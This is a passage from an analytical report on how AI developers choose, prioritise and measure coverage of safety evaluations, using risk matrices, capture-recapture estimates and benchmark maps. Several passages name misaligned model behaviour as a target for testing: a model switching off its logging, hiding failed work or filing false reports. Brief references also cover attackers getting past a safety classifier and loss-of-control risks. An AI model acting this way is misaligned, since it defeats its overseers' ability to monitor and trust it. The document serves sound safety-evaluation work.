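| An attacker gets past the classifier in another language | Yes | Safeguard evaluation in 20 languages | One usable set of weapon instructions: the company delays the release |
| Staff approve a change that stops the logging | Yes | Propensity evaluation with 3,000 coding tasks, plus a control test with 20 planted flaws | One attempt to stop the logging, or fewer than 18 flaws caught: the model may not edit code |
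| The company releases a retrained version that nobody tested | No | Control test | One mismatch in the last ten releases: no release until engineers find the cause |
| A former tester's account stays open | No | Control test | One open account without a contract: staff get no new model until procurement closes it |

In the row on the retrained version, the failure is that the company released a different file from the one it tested. Nobody has measured the retrained version's hacking skills, but the row doesn't call for a new capability evaluation. The company already has a hacking evaluation, and repeating it on the old file would not reveal the mismatch.

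The invented developer's staff went through all 58 risk issues and found that 34 didn't depend on the model and needed only control tests. For three of the other 24, nobody could name a result that would change a decision, so these went to the chief risk officer. The remaining 21 needed only 13 evaluations, because some issues could share one. Five of the evaluations tested capability, five tested propensity and three tested safeguards. These counts are also invented, and a real developer might get a very different split, but it would still have a list of evaluations with a reason for each.

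### One cyber risk and five things to audit

The best published example of going from a risk to a set of tests is the cyberattack case in the appendix to the paper by Gomez and colleagues. The appendix describes its examples as illustrative "rather than complete or factually accurate", so the case shows a technique and is not a factual account of any real company.

Gomez and colleagues map the pathways by which outsiders' misuse of a model could lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. They then break one pathway into steps and mark the points where a control should stop it. Each control point suggests an "auditable unit", a piece of the company's work that an auditor could examine separately. One unit, such as incident response, can apply to several pathways or risks.

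The table below gives their five units. The last column applies the four-question rule and is not part of their scheme.

| Auditable unit | Role in the pathway | What the auditor wants to establish | Test under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of dangerous cyber capabilities | Identifies the capability | The evaluation finds hacking ability before deployment | Capability evaluation, and a check on its quality |
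| Safety classifier | Restricts outputs | The classifier reliably blocks help with hacking when attackers try to get past it | Safeguard evaluation |
| Monitoring after deployment | Detects misuse | Monitoring picks up patterns of misuse in real traffic | Control test, possibly a safeguard evaluation |
| Incident response | Responds | The company can contain confirmed misuse and repair the damage | Control test |
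| Governance of the deployment decision | Decides | Decisions give proper weight to cyber risks | Control test |

Two of the five clearly call for a test of the model or its classifier. Monitoring could call for either a control test or a safeguard evaluation. In a control test, the auditor only checks that the logs are complete and that someone reads the alerts. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the monitoring holds under realistic pressure, for example by having testers pose as criminals, send the model suspicious requests for a week and count the alerts. This gives much better evidence, but a developer that files monitoring under "systems" may never think of it.

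No model evaluation would help with the last two units. In a sample audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, the company's logs kept too little of each conversation to investigate an incident, and routine deletion had removed important data before the investigation began. A model could pass every cyber evaluation even if its developer had this problem.

The example includes no propensity evaluation because, in the risk it covers, the attacker intends the harm and the model only has to be able to help. If the risk were instead that a model breaks into another company's computers while doing an ordinary task for staff, the developer would need to know what the model tends to do, and two of the five units (the classifier and the release decision) might not be involved.

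The example also does not cover the questions about results and thresholds. An auditor who asks whether the company gives "proper weight" to cyber risks needs something to compare the decision with. Elsewhere, Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing release decisions with the numerical limits in a company's statement of acceptable risk. This is a good control test if the company has written down such limits.

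### Choosing by capability threshold

Most large developers currently choose evaluations by capability. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first element it lists is the capability threshold, a level at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new protections. The developer picks a domain, such as cyberattacks, describes the level of capability that worries it, and chooses tests that would show whether a model has reached that level.

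One outcome Meta wants to prevent is a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date defences. Its framework links this outcome to an ability that testers can measure, which is solving complex "capture-the-flag" challenges as well as a professional. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met when an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to its model o3 takes a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months.

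This approach finds evaluations that a matrix might miss. For example, a model can become very good at changing people's minds even when post-training works, the release decision follows the rules and the servers stay up. Nothing has gone wrong in any of the invented developer's 12 processes, so a process owner might never write a row for this risk. A developer whose list of domains includes harmful manipulation will test for it every time. The same applies to a model that becomes able to do AI research by itself.

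However, capability thresholds are unlikely to lead anyone to plant flaws in code reviews or compare the tested file with the released one. They wouldn't obviously lead to the test with impossible tasks either, since a false report on a routine programming job is far less serious than the catastrophes the frameworks describe. They also give little guidance on harms outside the chosen domains. Nine of the 12 companies track two to four domains, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and most don't explain why they left others out. Cohere does explain that it rejects radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers the studies of their likelihood methodologically immature. Immature studies leave the likelihood of those risks uncertain, which seems a weak reason not to test for them.

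In some frameworks, the required protections can also depend on what competitors do. In the versions the assessment covers, OpenAI and Anthropic can each consider how much risk they add to what others already create. Under its framework, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. A developer with such a clause can set a threshold in advance and still not know what it will do when a model crosses it.

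### Choosing by paired indicators

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI want developers to start by setting a risk tolerance, the amount of risk they commit not to exceed. The developer then turns it into two kinds of measurement: a key risk indicator, which approximates the danger (such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks), and a key control indicator, which approximates how well the protections work (such as the share of attacks that get past a filter). If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a matching one, and if it can't, development stops until it can.

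In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a company must protect a model's weights at a particular security level if the model scores 60% on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The score, the security level and the risk limit depend on one another, so a company that accepts less risk must either strengthen the security or stop at a lower score. Campos and colleagues note that, in practice, developers have few good protections against the worst risks, so they can often adjust only the model's capability.

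Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts repeatedly to link the score to the damage. The experts might be asked which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by 10 percentage points. The tasks the experts chose would form a benchmark whose scores indicate risk outside the laboratory. But Campos and colleagues concede that such links are still hard to establish. A figure of 1% a year currently rests mostly on expert opinion.

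This approach covers events outside the company. Campos and colleagues want developers to track whether criminals are making more use of language models and whether new tools have made existing models more dangerous. A matrix of a developer's own processes doesn't naturally include either, though the head of monitoring could track them. The matrix does help developers find ordinary failures that nobody would model as a path to catastrophe, such as a contractor's forgotten account.

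The two methods combine easily, because a developer can answer the questions about results and thresholds with a pair of indicators. Campos and colleagues propose a risk register that lists each risk's owner, its inherent and residual level, and the control threshold that goes with each risk threshold. The invented developer could add the control threshold to its matrix as a column. This would also connect rows that the first question separates. For example, weight security needs only a control test, but the score on the hacking evaluation determines how strict the security must be.

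### Choosing by environment, attacker and capability

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests of 18 models in seven risk areas. The lab chose the tests by considering the environment where the model is used, the source of the threat, and the capability the threat requires. For each area, a "red line" marks an intolerable outcome and a "yellow line" gives early warning. A model beyond the yellow line needs stronger protections and a restricted release, and one beyond the red line should not be developed or deployed further until the risk comes down.

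For cyber risks, this analysis leads to two kinds of evaluation. The first covers a person with some knowledge who uses the model to attack known weaknesses more efficiently. Shanghai AI Lab tests this with Cybench's 40 professional-level tasks, in a sandbox (an isolated test system) with hacking tools and unrestricted internet access. The second covers a model that runs the whole attack itself, so it has to test every stage from reconnaissance to the final objective, against defences that make the model change its plans.

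A matrix would probably have only one row here, "an attacker uses the model to break into a company". That attacker could be a teenager or an intelligence service with a stock of undisclosed software flaws, and a test that suits one may reveal little about the other. The rule on splitting rows helps only if somebody notices that assessing the two requires different evidence. Naming the attacker and the environment in every misuse row would make this harder to overlook.

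The matrix does better on accidents because auditors designed it to catch operators' errors. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the web page for the Shanghai project, lists four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Accidents come from operators' errors or a model's misjudgements in critical infrastructure. But the seven areas that Shanghai AI Lab tests cover only the other three kinds.

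Shanghai AI Lab tested whether several models would cooperate in fraud, but did not give the result a colour rating, because a model's capability alone can't determine how risky collusion is.

The approaches can also help each other. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated five of the seven areas and added an experiment on training data, in which models became dishonest in unrelated subjects when as little as 1–5% of the data was flawed. The developer's matrix shows who is responsible for that data and when it changes. At the invented developer, the head of post-training should ask for a new honesty evaluation that includes subjects outside the batch whenever she buys a batch of example answers, even if only a few look bad.

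### How well the published frameworks do

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes in the most detail how developers say they will choose and use evaluations. Researchers at SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, divided into four equally weighted parts: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole effort. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

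Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor has already promised.

The frameworks are weak on the points that the last two of the four questions cover. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on its safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attacks may succeed. Most defined their capability thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. The highest score for having a clear policy to stop if protections fall short was 50%, which four companies received.

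All 12 frameworks also scored very low, between 0% and 10%, for processes that might reveal a kind of risk nobody had listed. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming might find new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks". But no company sets out to look for unlisted risks, or commits to revising its account of how harm could happen after its red team finds something.

Readers have reasons to discount the overall scores. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and both Campos and Papadatos worked on the assessment, so a low score partly measures how far a company's approach differs from SaferAI's own. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, and they note that other rankings differ. They put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the website AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.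 They scored Anthropic's framework from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

The scores also cover only what companies commit to in their frameworks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because its framework doesn't include it. Some companies may therefore look for unknown risks without having committed to doing so. Still, the finding about unknown risks is more reliable than the totals, because seeing that a document contains no process for identifying them takes much less judgement than choosing between scores of 25% and 50%.

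A matrix would help find some of these unknown risks. When the head of research engineering asked her colleagues what could go wrong, they identified a failure that no list of capability domains contains. But the four-question rule could make the remaining risks harder to find. It requires naming a result that would change a decision, which nobody can do for a danger they haven't thought of. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude every open-ended test.

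Campos and colleagues give an example of what the company would then miss. Risk analysts had assumed that a model could help with biological weapons only through knowledge from its training. Once models could read very long documents, a user could supply that knowledge in the request. The invented developer's row on virus papers has the same weakness. Even if its staff filtered every dangerous paper, scanned or not, out of the training data, a user could still paste one into a request. The virologists who test what the model knows would not notice this unless one of them happened to try it.

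Open-ended red teaming therefore needs to be exempt from the rule. The invented developer gives its red team and an outside firm two weeks with each new model, without assigning them a row. Campos and colleagues recommend sorting such teams' findings in stages and studying the serious ones more closely. The invented developer turns each serious finding into a new risk issue with an owner, who must answer the four questions about it before the release.

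## Measuring how much the evaluations cover

The red team can add a row to the matrix only for a risk issue it happens to find. Before signing a release, the chief risk officer wants to know how many risk issues are missing from the matrix and how many of the listed ones have evidence. A developer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a developer that lists three risk issues and tests all three has evidence for every row, but its matrix is probably missing almost all the risk issues that exist.

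List completeness is the share of the real risk issues that appear in the matrix. Evaluation coverage is the share of the listed risk issues for which adequate evidence exists. Multiplied together, they give the share of all the real risk issues for which the company has evidence:

share of real issues with evidence = list completeness × evaluation coverage

The company can calculate its coverage from its own files, but it can only estimate completeness because nobody knows how many real risk issues there are.

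### Estimating the length of the full list

Biologists can't count every fish in a lake either, so they catch some, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has tags, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces this method, called capture-recapture, to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord. It works for any finite set of things that two or more people search for separately. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives software faults and academic articles on a topic as examples.

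The invented developer can do this calculation because two teams listed the risk issues in the same 12 processes. (All the figures for the two teams are invented.) The process owners and their colleagues wrote the first list, and a team from the evaluation and risk departments wrote the second without seeing the first. After each team had compared its draft with the published lists, the first had 40 issues and the second had 30. Twelve issues were on both lists, so there were 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct issues.

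The first team had found 12 of the second team's 30 issues, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the real issues, the first team found about 40% of everything. Its 40 issues are then 40% of the total, so the total is 100. The general formula is:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / shared issues = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The estimated list completeness is therefore 58%, and about 42 risk issues are missing.

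This estimate is rough because it depends on only 12 matches. Statisticians often use Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives (41 × 31) / 13 − 1, or about 97. The usual 95% interval is about 65 to 129. Webster and Kemp calculate that such estimates are often too small, and they found substantial errors in some published uses of both formulas.

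The result also depends on who decides what counts as a match. One team might write "the model hides failed work" and the other "raters reward reports that look complete". The person merging the lists could count these as one risk issue or two. If she finds nine matches, the estimate rises to 133. If she matches more loosely and finds 15, it falls to 80.

### Why similar teams make the total too low

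The formula assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that an issue listed by one team is no more likely than any other issue to be listed by the other. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) warns that independence is often questionable in practice and that mistakes about it can bias the estimate. Independence is especially doubtful for two teams at the same company.

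Suppose the invented developer really has 150 risk issues. If the two teams were independent, their lists of 40 and 30 issues would share about eight (40 × 30 / 150). But both teams consist mostly of software engineers who have read the same incident reports, so both list the stolen password and miss what a lonely teenager might come to believe after months of talking to the model. This similarity adds four matches, which makes 12, and the formula again gives a total of 100 (40 × 30 / 12). The company then believes that its combined list of 58 issues (40 + 30 − 12) is 58% complete when it is really 39% complete (58 / 150).

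The same thing can happen if some issues are more obvious than others, since any two teams will tend to find the obvious ones. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes models for software bugs that account for some bugs being easier to find, some testers being better, or both. But these models need more than two searchers to work well. For inspections of software documents, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors.

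Published lists can also make the teams' own lists of issues more alike. Seven of the invented developer's 58 issues came from published lists. Suppose both teams added four of the seven, the first team alone added two, and the second team alone added one. Before these additions, the teams had 34 and 25 issues and shared eight, so the estimated total was about 106. Adding the seven issues lowered the estimate to 100, although the company's real risks had not changed. It is therefore better to base the estimate on the drafts each team wrote before opening any published list.

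The estimate could also be too high. If the second team consisted of doctors and lawyers who deliberately looked where engineers don't, few of its findings would match the first team's. A developer should still want such a team, because it will find more of the missing issues. If the two teams are similar, it is best to treat the estimate as a minimum.

### What separate teams found in hospitals

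Health-care researchers have tried this with real teams, using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team maps a process step by step and lists how each step could fail. This is close to what the invented developer's staff did, so the results are probably the best available evidence on how complete such lists are.

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) describes two multidisciplinary teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. In 2009, they separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team found about 50 ways the process could fail, but only 17 were on both lists. One team listed 21 causes and the other 32, with ten in common. Applied to the failures, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of about 147, so each team had found about a third of them, and the two together had found 83, or 56%.

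Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the teams' findings with incidents that staff at the trust had reported over three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine, almost a third of all the incidents, were omitted doses, a single type that neither team had listed.

Twenty-two incidents is a small number, and staff don't report everything. But this check has an advantage over capture-recapture, because an incident can reveal a problem that every team missed. Shebl and colleagues also invited 56 other health professionals to review the analysis. Only three replied, all senior doctors, and one pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

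*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service. One group found 61 risks in a two-hour structured "what if?" discussion, and the other found 72 in six hours using a health-care version of FMEA.

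Only 17 of the 61 risks had a full match on the other list, and 11 had a partial match. Potts and colleagues used Chapman's version of the capture-recapture calculation, counting each partial match as half, and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two lists together contained about 110 distinct risks, or 58% of that total, coincidentally the same as the invented developer's figure.

The estimate depended heavily on how risks were matched. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately on which risks matched, so they added a category for partial matches. With the simple formula, counting only full matches gives a total of roughly 265, while counting every partial match as full gives about 150.

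The groups were no better at agreeing on serious risks. The FMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None had a full match on the other list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk that a staff member might record the wrong dose.

Both groups' lists also largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, which investigations of past incidents had already identified as a key problem. Both groups worked from a diagram that covered only the steps under the service's own control. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure, and left it off the final list. Neither group mentioned the risk of injury from needles, which is surprising for a clinic that takes blood.

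A capture-recapture estimate can't correct for this. If both teams use the same map, neither will find the issues it leaves out, and those issues won't affect the number of matches. The invented developer gave both its teams the same table of 12 processes, so its estimate of 100 covers only the issues people could find using that table.

The two groups used different methods and had different members, so Potts and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. In the antibiotics study, both teams used the same method and still disagreed, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the people.

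The method of analysis probably matters as well. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students applied three techniques to the software of train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The techniques were FMEA, fault tree analysis (which works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it) and STPA, which also looks for dangerous interactions between parts that are all working. STPA led to a larger number of distinct safety requirements but took longer. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to use.

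That is some reason to add STPA to a breakdown by process, though the participants were students with little or no experience with these techniques. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by the number of different requirements each technique produced, and a longer list could still omit an important requirement that a shorter one includes.

Teams seldom compare methods. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that an analysis has found every significant risk. The hospital teams used systematic methods, and each still seems to have missed more than half of what there was to find. A developer with only one team's list should assume that the list is similarly incomplete.

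### Estimating unseen failures from test sessions

Red teaming offers another way to estimate what is missing. Statisticians call the method Good-Turing estimation, and it uses a count of the kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

Suppose the invented developer's red team runs 400 sessions with a new model, each session shows at most one failure, and eight kinds of failure appear exactly once. The chance that the next session shows a new kind is then about 8 / 400, or 2%. If customers hold 100,000 conversations a day, about 2,000 of them would contain a failure that isn't on the list. (This assumes that customers use the model as the red team did, which they won't.)

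A real session can contain several failures at once, which the standard method cannot handle directly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that can, and that gives an upper limit on the probability of an unseen failure. The limit is meant to remain valid however often testers check it, so a team can stop testing when the limit is low enough. In one of the paper's experiments, the limit held throughout testing at least as often as the intended 95%.

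This method doesn't measure how complete the list is. A catastrophe that happens once in a million sessions hardly affects the probability, yet it may be the most important missing row. The sessions also reveal only the model's failures, not problems such as a contractor's account that was left open. A developer could therefore use this method for its model's behaviour and two-team estimates for the whole matrix.

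### Counting the listed issues that have evidence

To calculate evaluation coverage, a developer must decide what counts as adequate evidence. The invented developer counts a row only if the test addresses the row's specific risk issue, not just its general topic, and the evaluators ran it on the version the company plans to use, with the same tools and access. The test must also be large enough to detect a breach of the threshold, so the row on logging needs all 3,000 of its coding tasks. If a row calls for two tests and the company has done only one, the row doesn't count yet.

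A covered row can still have a bad result. If the model tries to stop the logging in the 3,000 tasks, the company has very good evidence about that risk issue and shouldn't let the model edit code. Coverage measures how much the company knows about its listed risks, so even 100% coverage wouldn't make a model safe to release.

Plain coverage gives every row the same weight:

plain coverage = rows with adequate evidence / all rows

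A week before the planned release, the invented developer has adequate evidence for 29 of its 58 rows, so plain coverage is 50%. The breakdown below, also invented, shows where the gaps are.

| What the row needs | Rows | Rows with adequate evidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a control test | 34 | 22 | 65% |
| A test of the model, sometimes with a control test | 21 | 7 | 33% |
| A decision by the chief risk officer | 3 | 0 | 0% |
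| All rows | 58 | 29 | 50% |

The company has done much better on the control tests, perhaps because an auditor can finish many of them in an afternoon. The evaluators have finished a third of their work, but someone who saw only the total of 50% might assume they had finished half.

The three rows without a test stay in the total because the risks are still there. Removing them would raise coverage to 29 of 55, or 53%, without anyone learning anything new. Splitting one covered row into five would also raise coverage to 53%, or 33 of 62. This is one reason to decide how finely to divide the rows before counting.

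Coverage falls to 29% when unlisted issues are included, because the company has evidence for 29 of an estimated 100 risk issues. The formula gives the same answer (0.58 × 0.50 = 0.29). If the two teams missed another 50 issues because their training was similar, the figure is 29 of 150, or 19%. The chief risk officer should see both the 50% and the 29%, along with the reasons the 29% could be too high.

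### Giving severe issues more weight

In plain coverage, a forgotten account that exposes a few documents counts as much as instructions for a biological weapon. Severity-weighted coverage gives each row a weight for how much damage it could cause:

weighted coverage = total weight of rows with adequate evidence / total weight of all rows

The hypothetical developer classifies ten of its risk issues as severe and gives each a weight of 10. The other 48 each have a weight of 1. The developer has adequate evidence for four of the severe issues and 25 of the others.

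| Severity | Rows | Weight of each | Total weight | Rows with evidence | Weight with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 | 10 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| Other | 48 | 1 | 48 | 25 | 25 |
| All rows | 58 | | 148 | 29 | 65 |

Weighted coverage is 65 / 148, or 44%. It is lower than plain coverage because the company has tested its severe issues less thoroughly than the rest.

Nobody can say whether a severe issue is ten times as bad as a less severe one, but even a developer that cared about almost nothing except catastrophe would get a figure only slightly below 44%. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 would lower weighted coverage to 425 / 1,048, or 41%. However large the weight, the figure can't fall below 40%, the coverage of the severe issues alone. It is probably more useful to tell the chief risk officer that six of the ten severe issues have no adequate evidence, because she can then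 ask which six they are.

The weights also depend on who assigns them. Westgard reports that the two antibiotics teams had no agreement on the five most important failures, and that one team's risk scores added up to nearly four times the other's. In the warfarin study, the FMEA group listed two of the three risks that the "what if?" group chose as most important, but didn't rate either as a high risk. A developer can reduce this problem by having two people rate each row separately and discuss the rows where they differ, but a weighted figure will always depend on judgement.

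Severe issues can also be missing from the list. Suppose the invented developer's first team found seven of the ten severe issues, the second found five, and both found two. The capture-recapture estimate is then 7 × 5 / 2, or about 17 or 18 severe issues in total, and the company has adequate evidence for only four of them. This estimate is little more than a guess, because one match more or fewer would change it greatly, and with no matches the formula would divide by zero. Still, it suggests that seven or eight severe issues are missing, which is a good reason to ask a third team to look.

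### What benchmark maps measure

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage by starting with existing tests and asking which risks they address. Most of this work concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. Benchmarks can cover only rows that depend on the model. At the invented developer, 34 of the 58 rows need only a control test, so no collection of benchmarks could cover them.

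Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions into 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code. Its labels agreed well with those that experts gave to 597 questions by hand.

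The researchers then grouped the categories under the four systemic risks in the Code. They counted 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, for loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. This low percentage is hard to interpret.

Of the 844 questions, 813 were in the category of misalignment with human intent or values. Prandi and colleagues found that most of these are philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still switch off its logging. Without that category, only 31 questions remain, about 0.02% of the full set. The share that provides useful evidence about loss of control may therefore be far below 0.4%.

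The total number of questions is also an odd denominator, because two of the six benchmarks supply 89% of the questions. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the other is BBQ, a test of social bias. If a developer stopped using BBQ, the share of questions on loss of control would rise from 0.4% to 0.6% without any new tests. The 115,700 questions counted for MMLU appear to be mostly practice questions that come with the benchmark, since the test itself has only about 14,000.

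A question can also belong to several categories, so hallucination, bias and unreliability together have more entries than there are questions. Prandi and colleagues calculated 88% coverage for harmful manipulation by adding up category counts and dividing by the number of questions. Nearly all of that 88% comes from hallucination and bias, and a wrong answer to an ordinary factual question can count as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

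The researchers also calculated an average in which every benchmark counts equally, and some results changed substantially. The tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways accounts for about 1% of all questions but 12% of this average. Almost all of the questions about this tendency come from one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, which has only 2,500 questions.

The model classified no questions as being about evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, so the share for each is zero whatever the denominator. The 597 questions that the experts checked probably included none of these either, so the check can't show that the model would have classified one correctly. Still, it is plausible that multiple-choice exams don't test whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer. The finding applies only to those six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues note that developers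 also commission specialised tests, often confidential, from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

Benchmarks for AI agents, which act through tools as well as answering questions, address more of these dangers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 of them with ten categories of risk, including loss of human oversight and dangers from several agents working together. The benchmarks cover a broad range of risks, but Li and colleagues warn that the number of benchmarks covering a category often overstates how deeply they test it. The benchmarks also focus more on dangers from outside the agent, such as malicious instructions hidden on a web page, than on dangers from the agent's own goals.

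They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the same models came out safest on each. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common. The result was 0.10, no more than chance could produce. Some disagreement is reasonable because the four benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, but the result means that a developer can't use a good score on refusing harmful requests to fill the row on hidden instructions.

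In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only risks that researchers already knew and understood, while just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Adding benchmarks can therefore raise evaluation coverage, but it will do little to make the list of risks more complete. Only 72 of the benchmarks include a statement of their blind spots.

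Most of the benchmarks would also be a poor basis for severity weights. Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused about 98% of requests concerning self-harm and 95% of those involving hate. Because hateful requests are more common, the estimated exposure is about six times as high for hate. (Two of the paper's other examples don't follow from its formula, but these two do.)

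### Why a thousand questions can be worth less than ten

A count of questions measures how much material the testers used. A thousand questions can be weak evidence if they all test nearly the same thing, if the answers were in the model's training data, or if they measure knowledge when the risk depends on behaviour. Ten difficult tasks that closely resemble the model's real work may be more informative.

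In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) took more account of what each question contributes. They tested 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks, less than 1% of the number of questions in Prandi and colleagues' study. They linked each benchmark to a specific harm, and each harm to one of the Code's four systemic risks. On their public dashboard, readers can look up which benchmarks a loss-of-control score came from.

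Public questions may have been in the models' training data, so Emmerson and colleagues excluded the original wording from the scores. They asked each question in several altered forms, for example in a more casual tone, and also placed it in an invented workplace scenario with documents and pressure to finish a task. They calculated an average score for each model and a second score based only on its worst response to each question.

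The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages on a 100-point scale. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88 to 73, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72 to 36. Testing a single version of a question can therefore give a misleading idea of how a model will respond to an attacker, who can try other wordings.

Part of the drop is automatic, because the worst of several results can't be better than their average. Some rewrites also changed the request. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. The drop shows that a model's answers vary with the wording, but its size isn't a precise measure of danger.

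Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven across the four risks, and that reasonable experts could link the benchmarks to the risks differently. Of the 21 people they asked to try the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent. A chief risk officer who reads "50% coverage" could easily have the same trouble understanding what that figure doesn't represent.

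Counting tasks would be a misleading way to measure how much the invented developer's tests cover. The row on logging needs 3,000 coding tasks and the row on false reports needs 500 impossible ones, because those are the numbers the evaluators needed to detect a breach of each row's threshold. Each test therefore fills one row, and the company doesn't have six times as much evidence about logging. The logging row also needs 20 planted flaws, which add less than 1% to its number of tasks, but without them the row would still count as uncovered.

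## Choosing what to run first

A week before the planned release, the invented developer has no adequate evidence for 29 of its 58 rows. An auditor might finish the 12 missing control tests in a few days, but the 14 rows that still need a test of the model could take the evaluators weeks. Unless the chief risk officer postpones the release, she has to decide which tests to run first. Companies usually decide this by scoring each risk and starting with the highest score.

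### Ranking by likelihood and severity

The usual score, taken from control self-assessment, is likelihood times severity, each rated from 1 to 5. In the illustrative register from Gomez and colleagues, three risks have a score of 15: theft of the model's weights by a state, a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The risk that a dangerous capability evaluation misses something important has a score of 10.

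The register doesn't show the likelihood and severity behind each rating. On two five-point scales, a rating of 15 can only be 3 × 5 or 5 × 3, so it could mean a moderately likely catastrophe or a moderate harm that is almost certain. Someone with time for only one test would also have to choose among three risks with the same rating. The other columns give some reason to start with the weapons risk, which is rising and has no assessment date, while the other two have dates in the second half of 2025.

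Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan starts with the evaluation of cyber capabilities (100 days), followed by the safety classifier (100 days) and incident response (80 days). All three items come from their cyberattack example, so the plan doesn't show how an auditor would choose among the three risks rated 15.

### How financial auditors choose

Financial auditors can choose what to test without scoring every row by starting from materiality. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. For example, the auditor of a hypothetical company that earns $100 million a year might decide that errors totalling less than $5 million wouldn't mislead investors.

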